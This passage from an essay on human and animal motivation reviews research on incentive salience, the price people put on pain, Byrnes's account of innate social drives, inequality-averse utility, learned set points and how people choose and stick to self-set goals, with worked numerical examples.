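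Dickinson found the same with salt. Rats that had learned to work for salt did not work harder for it when they became short of sodium, unless they had first tasted salt in that state.

Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference to the cue. In their experiment, the lever was a cue for salt, and the rats were attracted to the lever itself, so they did not have to work out that some action would get them salt. When a rat decides whether to pull a chain, it seems to rely on its memory of how good the outcome was, and that memory stays the same until the rat tries the outcome again. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes further evidence for the effect of cues. Rats that had tasted salt mixed with a bitter or sour flavour sought out that flavour when they were depleted of salt, even though it no longer came with salt.

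So an animal may be drawn to a cue for something while its plans still treat the thing as worthless. *Liking versus Wanting* holds that a cue creates the goal of getting something because the animal has found it rewarding before. Dickinson's chain-pulling rats fit this account, but the salt rats don't, because they had never found the salt rewarding.

People may need less tasting than rats do to learn that a food's value has changed. The same paper notes that merely thinking about a food that recently made us ill disgusts us. But we have usually had a lifetime of being hungry, full, sick and well, so this doesn't show that we could correctly value something in a state we had never been in.

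### What people pay to avoid pain

If pleasure and pain are a common currency, people should put a fairly steady price on a given pain. In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) tested this with electric shocks. Volunteers felt a shock and could then spend money they had just received in an auction to avoid more shocks of the same kind.

Participants offered more money to avoid a medium shock when their other recent shocks had been mild than when those shocks had been severe. They also offered more when they had more cash in hand for that round, but their overall wealth had no such effect.

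These results are compatible with the idea that people compare pain and money on one scale at the moment of choice, but they show that the exchange rate depends on the pain people have recently felt. A price measured after mild shocks will be too high for someone who has just had severe ones. A hospital that asked patients what pain relief was worth to them would get different answers depending on how much pain they had been in that day. Cabanac could predict when people would leave his cold room from their ratings in earlier sessions, but he had kept the conditions much the same.

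People who would pay to avoid a shock in one situation may choose to have one in another. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues with 55 students, 76 percent of whom said they would pay not to have a mild shock again. The researchers then left each student alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except think or press a button that delivered the shock. Twenty-five of them pressed it, usually once or twice, though one pressed it 190 times. The result held among those who had said they would pay to avoid the shock. Boredom may not explain this, since the students who shocked themselves did not report being more bored than the others.

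A defender of utility would say that these people faced different outcomes. A shock that interrupts a dull quarter of an hour differs from one in a busy laboratory, and a medium shock may really feel worse after a mild one than after a severe one. Economists' models of habit formation already make the utility of something depend on what a person is used to. The volunteers might also have been unsure how bad a series of shocks would be, and judged it from recent ones. Both replies are reasonable, but they put the person's recent history into her utility function. An observer then needs to know that history, and exactly how it affects her, to predict what she will pay.

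The effect of cash is harder to explain this way. In the standard theory, richer people pay more to avoid pain because each pound matters less to them. But the woman from the insurance example has £10,000, and her utility is the square root of her wealth. Giving her another pound lowers the value of the next one by about 0.005 percent, far too little to change her bid. The theory could explain the volunteers' behaviour only if they valued the money for one round separately from everything else they own.

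## Innate social drives

People also work for rewards that meet no bodily need, such as a friend's recovery or a manager's praise. Keramati and Gutkin left open how their model would explain social rewards. Byrnes has worked on the problem since 2019 and proposes that people have built-in circuits that respond to how others seem to feel.

### Two parts of the brain

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It begins life with rules for learning but no content, so its first outputs are random. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains reactions shaped by evolution, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and innate drives, which produce the rewards that train the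 learning subsystem. Wanting to get out of debt is not an innate drive, because nobody is born with the concept of debt.

Byrnes argues that innate reactions need their own sensory equipment. A mouse runs when a dark shape grows larger overhead, which often means that a bird is coming. The genome can't connect this reaction to the cells in the visual cortex that represent birds, because learning determines which cells those are. So the mouse's brainstem has its own crude detector for such shapes.

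Recent maps of the mouse brain fit this division. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types of neuron. They argue that general-purpose learning needs many copies of the same parts, while each built-in reaction needs specialized parts. They also count compassion and social bonding among the innate drives, but we can't tell from the number of cell types which drives those cells serve.

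### How a drive could respond to someone else's pain

Suppose the office worker gets a text message saying that her friend has broken an arm, and feels bad at once. Her concepts of this friend, broken arms and text messages are all learned. They are patterns of activity in her cortex, with no labels that an innate circuit could use. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how an innate circuit can respond to "my friend is hurt" without access to what the words mean.

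Innate reactions to crying or pained faces would not be enough, because the message contains neither. Byrnes also notes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

He sets out his solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, last revised in May 2026. It starts with rough detectors in the brainstem for human faces, voices and ways of walking. Any of them can trigger what he calls the social attention reflex, a fast, involuntary shift of attention to the other person.

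The reflex also has to work when nobody else is in the room. Byrnes proposes that groups of cells, many of them in the amygdala and nearby areas, learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from what the cortex is representing. The prediction can itself set off the reaction, so someone who reacts innately to the sight of a spider comes to react to the word "spider" too. When the office worker thinks of her friend, the thought can set off her social attention reflex in the same way.

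Another predictor learns to connect a person's concepts of feelings with the feelings themselves. When she is in pain and attends to it, her concept of pain is active at the same time as the innate pain signal, and the predictor links the two. Byrnes suggests that it learns only while she is attending to her own body. If she reads a novel about a furious man, her concept of anger is active even though she may be calm, so a predictor that kept learning while she read would gradually lose the link between the concept and the feeling.

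When she reads the message, the social attention reflex fires and, for a fraction of a second, also turns her attention away from her own body. Her concepts of feelings no longer have to match what she feels, so they can fit her friend's situation instead, and the concept of pain becomes active. The predictor responds as it would to her own pain and sends a signal to the steering subsystem. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes this signal to a circuit for other people's feelings. This gives the innate circuit the information it needs without access to the concept of a friend or an arm.

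A commenter objected that the thought "she's happy" may have too little in common with feeling happy for this to work. Byrnes replied that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts that share the concept of juggling, and that thoughts about feelings overlap similarly. Some overlap seems likely, since we use the same words for our own feelings and other people's, but it is less clear that it is strong enough to drive an innate reaction.

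### From compassion to the wish for approval

Once a signal for someone else's pleasure or pain exists, a simple circuit could turn it into a reward. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but it amounts roughly to this:

reward = friend-or-enemy value × arousal × how good the other person seems to feel

The first term is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Arousal is a brief bodily reaction that reflects how much is at stake with the other person. Suppose a neighbour, a manager and a rival all seem equally upset, at −3. If the neighbour counts as a friend (1) with low stakes (1), the reward is −3, so the office worker finds the neighbour's distress unpleasant. The manager is also a friend, but with stakes of 2, so the reward is −6. The rival has a value of −1 and stakes of 1, so the reward is +3, which means the same circuit produces spite as well as compassion.

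Byrnes thinks it also produces the wish for approval. The social attention reflex fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with the office worker or walks up and says hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. If he seems pleased, she gets a reward just as he is having a pleasant thought about her, and over time she learns to want people to think well of her.

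In *Social drives 1*, he sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

| | Other person isn't thinking about her | Other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants him to be happy | Approval: she wants him to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants him to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

Sympathy doesn't always lead to help. A woman finds her friend's suffering unpleasant to think about, so she can get relief by helping him or by thinking about something else. She might also persuade herself that he is doing fine, or start to see him as an enemy.

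In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes argues that people find approval rewarding, and he uses this to explain why they seek credit, avoid blame, pursue status and follow norms. People take their norms from whoever matters to them, which is why a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. Imagining someone's approval gives a faint version of the same reward, which he identifies with pride. He guesses that people imagine approval thousands of times a day, perhaps without noticing.

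Byrnes is sure about the detectors and the first kind of predictor, fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and much less confident about the circuits for particular drives. Nobody has found the cells that would represent friend or enemy. Experiments with rats give limited support. Rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes accepts that they may do so without representing the trapped rat's feelings, for instance if they find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

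Byrnes also attributes concern for others and the desire for approval to one circuit, yet some people care a great deal about approval and little about others' suffering. He explains the difference by when the circuit fires. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people across the room will mostly learn to want approval. This explanation is reasonable, but it lets the theory fit almost any mixture of the two motives. His claim that arousal multiplies social rewards but does not affect most other drives offers a better test. If it is right, people with weak arousal should care less about both others and approval, yet get as hungry as anyone else. He thinks weak arousal explains sociopathy.

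### Craving company

If people need company, going without it should produce something like hunger. Livia Tomova and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 40 adults, who spent ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. After each session, the researchers scanned the participants' brains while showing them pictures of food, social activities and flowers.

After isolation, the participants felt lonely and craved company. Pictures of social activities activated the midbrain, much as pictures of food did after fasting. The scans focused on an area with many dopamine neurons, so the result probably concerns wanting more than liking. The two cravings differed in the striatum. According to *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, a review of this research, social cues activated the caudate, while food cues activated the nucleus accumbens.

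Another comparison of the two kinds of deprivation, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, found that isolation made people lonelier and going without food made them hungrier, but neither did both. Both cravings grew with time. The effects of food deprivation were almost twice as large, so a day alone seems to be a milder deprivation than a day without food.

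Tomova found that chronically lonely people showed a weaker midbrain response to isolation and reported less craving. This is hard to explain with a simple set-point model. If loneliness measured the distance from a set point, these people should have started with a larger deficit and craved company more. Perhaps their set point had moved, or they had learned to expect little from other people.

Isolation may affect more than the desire for company. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that mice sought more contact after a short isolation and then gradually lost interest, as a hungry animal does during a meal, but they had also eaten more while they were alone. *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025) links isolation in adolescents to changes in how they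 pursue and learn about rewards.

These experiments show that people can crave company, but not that the need is innate, since people also crave things they have learned to depend on, such as their phones. Studies of particular cells are better evidence of innateness. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which researchers stimulated different groups of cells in the steering subsystem of rodents. Stimulating some groups produced thirst or nausea, and stimulating one produced something like the experience of isolation.

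### Two agents that share a need

Someone can crave company without caring how their companions feel. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used simulations to find out when agents that regulate their own bodies would also help each other. They based the simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner has none. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low unless it gets food. The possessor can eat the food to restore its own energy or pass it to restore its partner's. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

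An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. In some versions, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low. The combined drive is 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55. Passing the food lowers it to about 0.08, a reward of 1.47. By not eating, the possessor also takes a 10 percent chance of losing its own energy, an average penalty of about 0.29, so passing is clearly worthwhile. Without the added term, the possessor would run the same risk and get no reward for passing.

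| The possessor | What it learns to do |
|---|---|
| Neither observes nor shares its partner's need | Rarely passes food |
| Observes the need but doesn't share it | Rarely passes food |
| Shares the need but can't observe it | Passes food often, needed or not |
| Observes and shares the need | Passes food more often when its partner is low |

In another version, the possessor had to infer its partner's energy from an outward display, a set of five numbers representing a facial expression. It learned to infer its own energy from its own display, then applied the same rule to its partner's display. In a task where the possessor also had to fetch and carry the food, pairs lasted about 350 steps when it only observed its partner's need, 2,100 when it only shared that need, and 2,600 to 2,800 when it did both. As in Byrnes's theory, the agent applied what it had learned from its own states to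 someone else. This worked because both agents produced the same display in the same state, which is only partly true of people.

These simulations show what is possible, but not what people do. Yoshida and Man wrote the partner's need into the possessor's drive, so the possessor unsurprisingly learned to help. The more informative result is that observing the need made almost no difference by itself. That result depends on the set-up, because the partner in these tasks could not return a favour. People who feel nothing for each other might still help if they expected something back.

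### Other people's payoffs in a utility function

A utility theorist can account for kindness without any drives, by including other people's payoffs in the utility function. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality. For someone who gets x while another person gets y, it is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, α measures how much a person minds having less than someone else, and β measures how much that person minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, and that β is between 0 and 1.

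Suppose a woman has $10 to divide with a stranger, and her utility is the amount she keeps minus β times how far ahead she is. If her β is 0.6, keeping everything gives her a utility of 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, keeping $8 gives 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, and an even split gives 5, so she gives half. If her β is 0.3, the same options give 7, 6.2 and 5, so she keeps everything.

The same function explains why people turn down unfair offers. Suppose the stranger can reject the division, in which case both get nothing. If his α is 1, accepting $2 out of $10 has a utility of 2 − 1 × 6 = −4, so he would reject it. A purely selfish person would accept any positive amount, but in experiments many people reject low offers.

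Yoshida and Man's coupled agent always benefits when its partner does better. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, by contrast, a person who dislikes inequality is worse off when someone who already has more than her gets another dollar, even if the two are friends. Byrnes's circuit could produce either reaction, depending on whether she sees the other person as a friend or an enemy.

### Paying to leave unseen

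Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) gave dictators $10 to divide, but also let them take $9 and leave. If they left, the receiver would get nothing and would never know there had been a game.

About a third of the dictators left, though Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts that none would. Leaving gives the dictator $9 and the receiver nothing, which is worth 9 × (1 − β). Staying and keeping all $10 is worth 10 × (1 − β), which is more for any β below 1. A generous dictator could also have stayed, kept $9 and given the receiver $1.

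In a private version of the game, the receiver never learned about the game, whatever the dictator did, and any gift was included in the payment for another task. Almost no dictators left. This rules out the explanation that a dictator stops comparing herself with the receiver once she leaves, because that would have been a reason to leave the private game too. Dana, Cain and Dawes concluded that people often give to avoid violating others' expectations rather than out of concern for others' welfare.

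The result favours models in which people care about what others think and feel, not only about who gets how much. It fits Byrnes's theory well. Only a receiver who knows about the game may be disappointed and think badly of the dictator, and paying a dollar to leave is much like looking away from a suffering friend. But the experiment can't distinguish a wish for approval from a wish to spare the receiver disappointment, and it can't show whether either wish is innate. A utility theorist could also repair the model by including the receiver's disappointment in the outcome.

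Byrnes wouldn't expect leaving to remove all the discomfort. In *Social drives 2*, he argues that people feel some reluctance to break a norm even when they are sure nobody will find out, much as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious although she knows it can't escape. He adds that the reluctance may be very small, and that people who are confident of getting away with something may well do it.

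### Are social motives learned?

People might want approval only because it has led to other rewards. A baby learns that smiling adults bring food and comfort, so smiles could gain value as the ice-cream van's chime did for the boy. Harry Harlow tested a version of this idea in the 1950s by giving infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother even when only the wire one gave milk, so attachment doesn't come from feeding alone. It could still come from an innate liking for soft things, which isn't especially social.

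Social drives may also come from culture. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a widely held view that people have psychological machinery dedicated to learning local rules, obeying them and punishing those who don't. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that the evidence supports an account based on cultural evolution better than the claim that people inherit this machinery genetically.

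Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking that the wish for approval is innate:

- Children crave admiration from a very early age, including when it brings them no obvious benefit.
- He would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him.
- He believes that people in all cultures want approval.
- People differ widely in how much they want it, and some psychopaths seem not to want it at all. He finds this more typical of innate sensitivities, such as those to pain and hunger, than of useful habits that everyone picks up.

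None of this evidence settles whether the wish for approval is innate. Even a very young child has had many chances to learn that it is good to have pleased adults around. Someone who learned to value their parents' approval could come to value a film star's too. The wish could be universal because adults raise children in every culture, and children could learn it from being raised. Differences between people could also come from learning, since people vary widely in what they learn.

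Byrnes and Heyes may disagree less than they seem to. The circuit Byrnes proposes contains no norms and nothing specialised for handling them. It rewards a person when people who matter to her seem pleased, and she learns from them what pleases them. Culture could therefore supply all the norms, as long as the wish for approval was innate.

Punishment is harder to explain this way. A commenter on *Social drives 2* pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Byrnes replied that this happens in two stages. People first get angry at those who make their lives worse, for example when one sister wants pizza and the other argues for sushi. Everyone then learns that anger at someone is a sign of disliking what he does, so a woman can impress an honest friend she admires by getting angry at liars. The first stage needs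 something that turns a person who gets in the way into an enemy, and Byrnes says he hasn't worked out how that happens.

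## Goals that people set for themselves

Hunger, pain and the wish for approval explain much of human behaviour, but people also pursue goals that nobody is born with, such as finishing a crossword in an evening or a marathon after months of training. People choose these goals or pick them up from friends and advertisements, and then often work as hard for them as they would for food.

### The reward paradox

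In the standard reinforcement learning model, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number that measures how well it did. When programmers train an agent to play Ms. Pac-Man, this number is the change in the game's score. The agent doesn't have to judge whether eating a pellet was good, because it receives the number separately from its observations.

Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that the world doesn't provide rewards, so each agent has to compute its own. They call this the "reward paradox". A person who bites into an apple gets a taste, which is a sensation like any other, and her brain has to work out how good it is.

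Evolution partly explains what people find rewarding, since they inherit circuits that make food rewarding when they are hungry. But a hamburger is also worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian. A reinforcement learning theorist can treat hunger, like the hamburger, as part of the agent's environment. Juechems and Summerfield think it is much harder to defend treating moods and moral convictions this way.

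### Learned set points

Their solution extends homeostatic RL, which defines reward as a decrease in the body's distance from its set points. They propose that people also learn set points for things like savings, professional status and moral worth, and that progress towards any of these is rewarding. Some of these variables drift when people neglect them, as the body's do. For example, credit card debt grows if nobody pays it off.

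Putting money in the bank then works like the hiker's drink of water. A deposit is rewarding to a woman who is short of her savings target, but once she has reached the target, another deposit has a negative reward because it takes her past it.

The negative reward looks wrong, since few people mind having more money than they planned. Juechems and Summerfield concede that a set point for wealth sounds odd, but cite evidence that some people act as if they had one. Taxi drivers, for example, tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days when they would earn the most by carrying on.

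They also argue that learned set points make big decisions manageable. A school student who chose a career by model-based RL would have to search an impossibly large number of futures for the most rewarding one. On their account, she first picks a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, then looks for whatever brings her closer to it. She needs to get into law school, so she has to do well in her exams, so she stays in tonight. This is closer to how most people would describe choosing a career, although it doesn't explain how she came to pick law.

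In a related experiment, participants managed a virtual zoo. On each turn they chose between some lions and some elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. A zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Adding 3 lions would raise this to 5, while adding 5 elephants would leave it at 2. Participants weighed the size of the offers and the imbalance in their zoo about equally. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that neuroeconomists link to a common currency for value, rose with how much a choice corrected the imbalance, not with the total number of animals.

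The choices are weak evidence for learned set points because a balanced zoo earned the most money, so someone who cared only about money would have behaved in much the same way. The brain activity is more informative, but Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary because both lions and elephants were eventually converted into money. A better test would pay people the same for any mix of animals and see whether those who had decided to keep a balanced zoo still corrected imbalances.

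The theory also doesn't fully explain where the set points come from. If reward is progress towards a goal, a person can choose a goal for its reward only if they already have another goal to measure progress by. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs lead to simple goals, which lead to more abstract ones, and that people get some goals from others. They say they don't know how people compute goals, and they suspect that the process is partly arbitrary.

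### Choosing goals by expected surprise

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a rule for choosing goals. The agent picks a goal and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to reach it, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Picking the next goal is the hard part, because an agent that chose by value alone would keep picking the nearest achievable goal, like someone who solves a maze and then keeps walking back to the exit.

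Gershman's agent instead prefers goals that will turn out better than it expects. It adds up the prediction errors it can expect along the way, counting later ones for less:

U = δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

Each δ is a temporal-difference error, like those in the ice-cream example. In the sum, every estimate after the first cancels out, which leaves

U = V − V̂

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal and V̂ is the agent's estimate at the start. The cancellation works only if the estimates stay fixed, or change slowly, while the agent adds up the errors.

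Suppose a guitarist is thinking of learning a song. Its true value to her is 10, but she estimates it at 6, so U, the difference, is 4. As she practises and finds out how much she enjoys it, her estimate rises to 8 and U falls to 2. Once the estimate reaches 10, U is 0 and the goal no longer motivates her.

People do return to things they have mastered, so Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, where α is between 0 and 1. The last column of the table uses α = 0.5.

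| Goal | V | V̂ | U | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A song she already plays well | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| A new song that she underrates | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| A concerto far beyond her | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A song that she overrates | 6 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

She learns the new song first, but still gets something from the old one. This fits experiments in which people preferred tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for them.

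The guitarist can't apply this rule directly, because calculating V − V̂ requires knowing V, and if she knew V she would correct her estimate and expect no surprise. She would need a rougher way to tell which goals are likely to exceed her expectations, perhaps from how fast she has been improving. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

If people seek positive surprise, a win should please them for a while and then stop mattering. This idea accounts well for adaptation. People get used to good things, and lottery winners are not in general happier than other people. In one gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on their recent prediction errors.

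Gershman also uses the idea that agents seek prediction errors to explain why people like things to improve. Many people prefer rising wages to falling ones, even when the rising wages add up to less. He argues that prediction errors are roughly proportional to the rate at which estimated value increases, so an agent that seeks them will like rewards that grow.

But his formula does not give this result by itself. With γ at 0.9, payments of 1, 2 and 3 have a V of 5.23, while the same payments in reverse have a V of 5.61 because the largest comes first. If a worker's estimate is the same for both sequences, U favours the falling wages. It favours the rising wages only if she underestimates them by more than the falling ones. If she expects every payment to match the first, her estimates are 2.71 for the rising sequence and 8.13 for the falling one, so U is 2.52 for the rising wages and −2.52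 for the falling ones. This expectation might describe someone who starts a job without knowing what raises to expect, but it is less plausible for someone comparing two pay schedules that she can read in full.

The rule looks most flexible when Gershman applies it to information. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing. He explains this by supposing that their estimates are too optimistic, so they expect a test to bring bad surprises. Pigeons will choose an option that gives food half the time over one that always does, if coloured lights show them early whether food is coming. Here he supposes that their estimates are too pessimistic, so news is good on average.

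If researchers can choose the sign of the error after seeing the behaviour, the rule can explain both seeking and avoiding information. Gershman does give an independent reason for the pigeons' pessimism: a long delay between light and food makes the food harder to value. The birds' preference is strongest when the delay is long. To test the rule properly, researchers would have to measure people's estimates first and then predict which goals they choose, and Gershman leaves that to future experiments.

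### Children who take the hard way

Like Gershman's agent, young children at play seem to choose their goals freely but pursue each one efficiently. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) gave 38 four- and five-year-olds two simple errands. In one room, some pencils stood in a cup on a low desk and others hung on the wall, some of them so high that a child had to jump to reach them. In the other room, a box of stickers sat on the floor in the centre of a spiral of coloured dots. Each child did one errand to help the experimenter and the other as a game.

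| Errand | Took the costly route when helping | Took the costly route when playing |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Both | 7 of 38 (18%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |

The combined difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for the pencils alone could well be (p = 0.10), so most of the evidence comes from the stickers.

The children behaved systematically when they played. All 13 who took a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round it five times. Chu and Schulz call such play "conditionally rational", meaning efficient given the child's own rules.

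In a second pair of experiments, 80 children of the same ages looked for a ball in drawers or for a button that played music. When they needed it to work a toy, 19 began with the larger set of drawers or buttons. When they were playing hide-and-seek, 54 chose the larger set, and 36 of those 54 correctly said that the smaller one would be easier. They knew they were making things harder. (Hide-and-seek with a single drawer isn't much of a game.)

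Chu and Schulz told the children to play, so the results may partly reflect what children think the word means. They doubt that children simply like difficulty, since few would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. They suggest that children enjoy changing the costs and rewards for themselves, and that inventing problems helps people come up with ideas they would not otherwise have had. Their experiments establish the behaviour but do not test this explanation.

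### Round numbers in the marathon

Adults also set themselves arbitrary targets, but these are usually hard to observe. Economists still disagree about whether taxi drivers have a daily income target, partly because they can't observe any such target and it may differ from driver to driver. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014) studied marathon runners in *Reference-Dependent Preferences* because most runners think about their times in relation to round numbers.

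Among more than nine million marathon finishing times, 51.4 percent more runners finished in the minute just under three hours than in the minute just over. Finishing times clustered similarly before the other hour and half-hour marks. Neither qualifying times for the Boston Marathon nor official pacesetters explained the clusters. Some of the effect came from planning, and some from the last 2.195 kilometres, where runners on course to just beat a round number were more likely to speed up and less likely to slow down.

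A utility function that jumps at a target can make finishing times cluster near it. Suppose a runner is on course to finish a marathon in 4:01. Each minute she saves is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but the first takes 1.2 units of extra effort and the second takes 1.5. Without a target, she won't speed up. If finishing in under four hours is worth an extra 3, she will run two minutes faster, because she gains 5 for an effort of 2.7. A kink at the target can also produce clusters, as in prospect theory, if each minute behind the target counts for more than each minute ahead of it.

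The clusters of finishing times alone don't show that choosing a goal creates value, because every runner might have the same fixed liking for round numbers. Allen and colleagues found that runners who realise they can't reach their original target may adopt a slower round number during the race, but a fixed value function with a jump at every half hour would also predict that.

Two related studies give stronger evidence about the effects of runners' goals. In one, runners' satisfaction jumped at the point where they met their own stated goals. In the other, researchers asked some runners to state a goal before the race and asked the rest only for demographic information. The question didn't change how many runners had a goal, but experienced runners who answered it set more ambitious goals and ran faster. Ability and liking for round numbers should have been the same on average in both groups,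 so the goals themselves probably affected how hard they ran.

### Sticking with a goal

If a chosen goal changes how people value things, they should sometimes keep pursuing it after a better one appears. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, tested this with a game in which 30 people filled fishing nets with crab, fish or octopus. A net could hold only one kind and earned a reward only when full. Players who switched to another kind lost everything in the net. The amount of each kind on offer drifted from turn to turn and occasionally jumped.

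If a player's net holds 20 animals and already contains 12 crabs, filling it at 2 crabs a turn will take four more turns. If octopuses then become available at 10 a turn, she could empty the net and fill it with octopuses in two turns. She should switch unless she expects the offers to change again soon.

Holton and colleagues compared the players with a model that simulated future offers and chose whatever would fill the net fastest. This model predicted people's choices better than simpler strategies, but people still stayed with their current catch too long, and this bias grew as the net filled. In the model, the crabs already in the net favor continuing, so a sensible reluctance to waste them does not fully explain the bias.

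As the net filled, players responded less to falls in the current offer and to rises in the others, and their response to the others faded faster. In a separate memory task between turns, they were quicker and more accurate at recalling where the symbol for their current catch had appeared, although this had no effect on the game. Players with the largest advantage in accuracy for that symbol also tended to persist the most.

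Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 26 people with brain damage. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex persisted less and did better as a result. So the extra commitment was a mistake, at least in this game. It could still be useful in everyday life, where constantly reconsidering a goal takes time and attention.

### Before and after choosing

In their Rubicon model, the psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer separated choosing a goal from pursuing it. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, O'Reilly builds on this model and argues that people use different value functions in the two phases. When choosing, a person compares possible goals cautiously. Once she is pursuing one, she concentrates on finishing it, may neglect other needs, and finds it unpleasant to give up.

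O'Reilly uses the difference to explain procrastination. A man puts off his tax return because, while he is choosing, easier and more immediately rewarding tasks look better. A deadline makes him start, and he finds it isn't so bad. The next year he puts it off again. If he had merely overestimated how unpleasant it would be, he should have learned otherwise the first time.

That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because he may forget over a year, or care much more about tonight's boredom than next month's fine. O'Reilly also discusses people who do the harder task first, and suggests that they want to stop dreading it. A theory that explains both habits needs to predict which one a person will show. O'Reilly's rough answer is that people do a hard task first when they can't avoid it.

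The fishing game partly supports his distinction, since players' sensitivity to other options changed after they chose. But it changed gradually as the net filled. Holton and colleagues argue that two entirely separate phases would make it hard to explain how people abandon a goal when they need to.

Molinaro and Collins (2023) go further than O'Reilly, arguing in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* that a goal affects what a person notices and which actions she considers, as well as what she finds rewarding. For example, two skiers at the top of the same slope may have different goals. One is looking for her friends, so she scans the crowd and takes the shortest way down to them. The other is racing, so she watches the gates and has to pass each one on the correct side. Crossing the finish line is rewarding only for the racer.

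They therefore define reward as a signal that measures how well the agent is doing on its current goal. In support, they cite experiments in which people treated new and otherwise meaningless outcomes as rewards, and learned from them, as soon as those outcomes served a goal. When all the items in a set are valuable, people are faster to pick the best one but slower to pick the worst. If value alone determined how people responded, changing the instruction should not reverse the effect.

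Defining all reward in terms of goals is too narrow unless "goal" covers the body's needs as well. A skier who breaks her leg is in pain whether she was racing or looking for friends. Molinaro and Collins do count satisfying hunger and thirst as goals, which solves the problem but makes the claim less surprising. More interestingly, people can also add new rewards by adopting new goals.

Their account is circular in the same way as Juechems and Summerfield's, because they think people choose goals by their value, and that value depends partly on people's current goals. They suggest that this circularity is real and may explain how interests develop. For example, someone takes up running because her friends run, and finishing a race is rewarding because it was her goal. That reward raises the value of running goals, so she picks another.

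### Are chosen goals only means?

A defender of expected utility can say that people set goals to get what they ultimately want, and that the goals don't change what that is. On this view, the student wants to become a lawyer because she expects money and respect, and settling on one career saves her from reconsidering it every morning. O'Reilly's view is close to this, since he holds that biological needs ultimately drive all goals. If the defender is right, a person's fixed utilities should predict which goals she adopts and when she drops them.

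Fixed tastes can easily explain the children's games. A child who enjoys jumping will jump for a pencil when she has time to play and take one from the cup when an adult needs it, and her tastes need not have changed between the two rooms. A fixed liking for round numbers also fits the marathon clusters, but that explanation would still have to account for why asking runners for a goal made some of them faster. Perhaps stating a goal to a researcher made them want to avoid the embarrassment of missing it.

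Even very odd goals can be means to something ordinary. Gershman mentions a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. He may have started because he wanted fame or beer. After the first 40,000, continuing was also by far the easiest way for him to hold a record of any kind.

Persistence is harder to explain. In the fishing game, only full nets earned a reward, so a goal that served as a tool for earning rewards would have let players switch sooner. Molinaro and Collins describe an even simpler case, in which participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they set off, a supposedly random disruption moved them closer to the other target. Switching would have been faster, but they typically kept going towards the target they had chosen.

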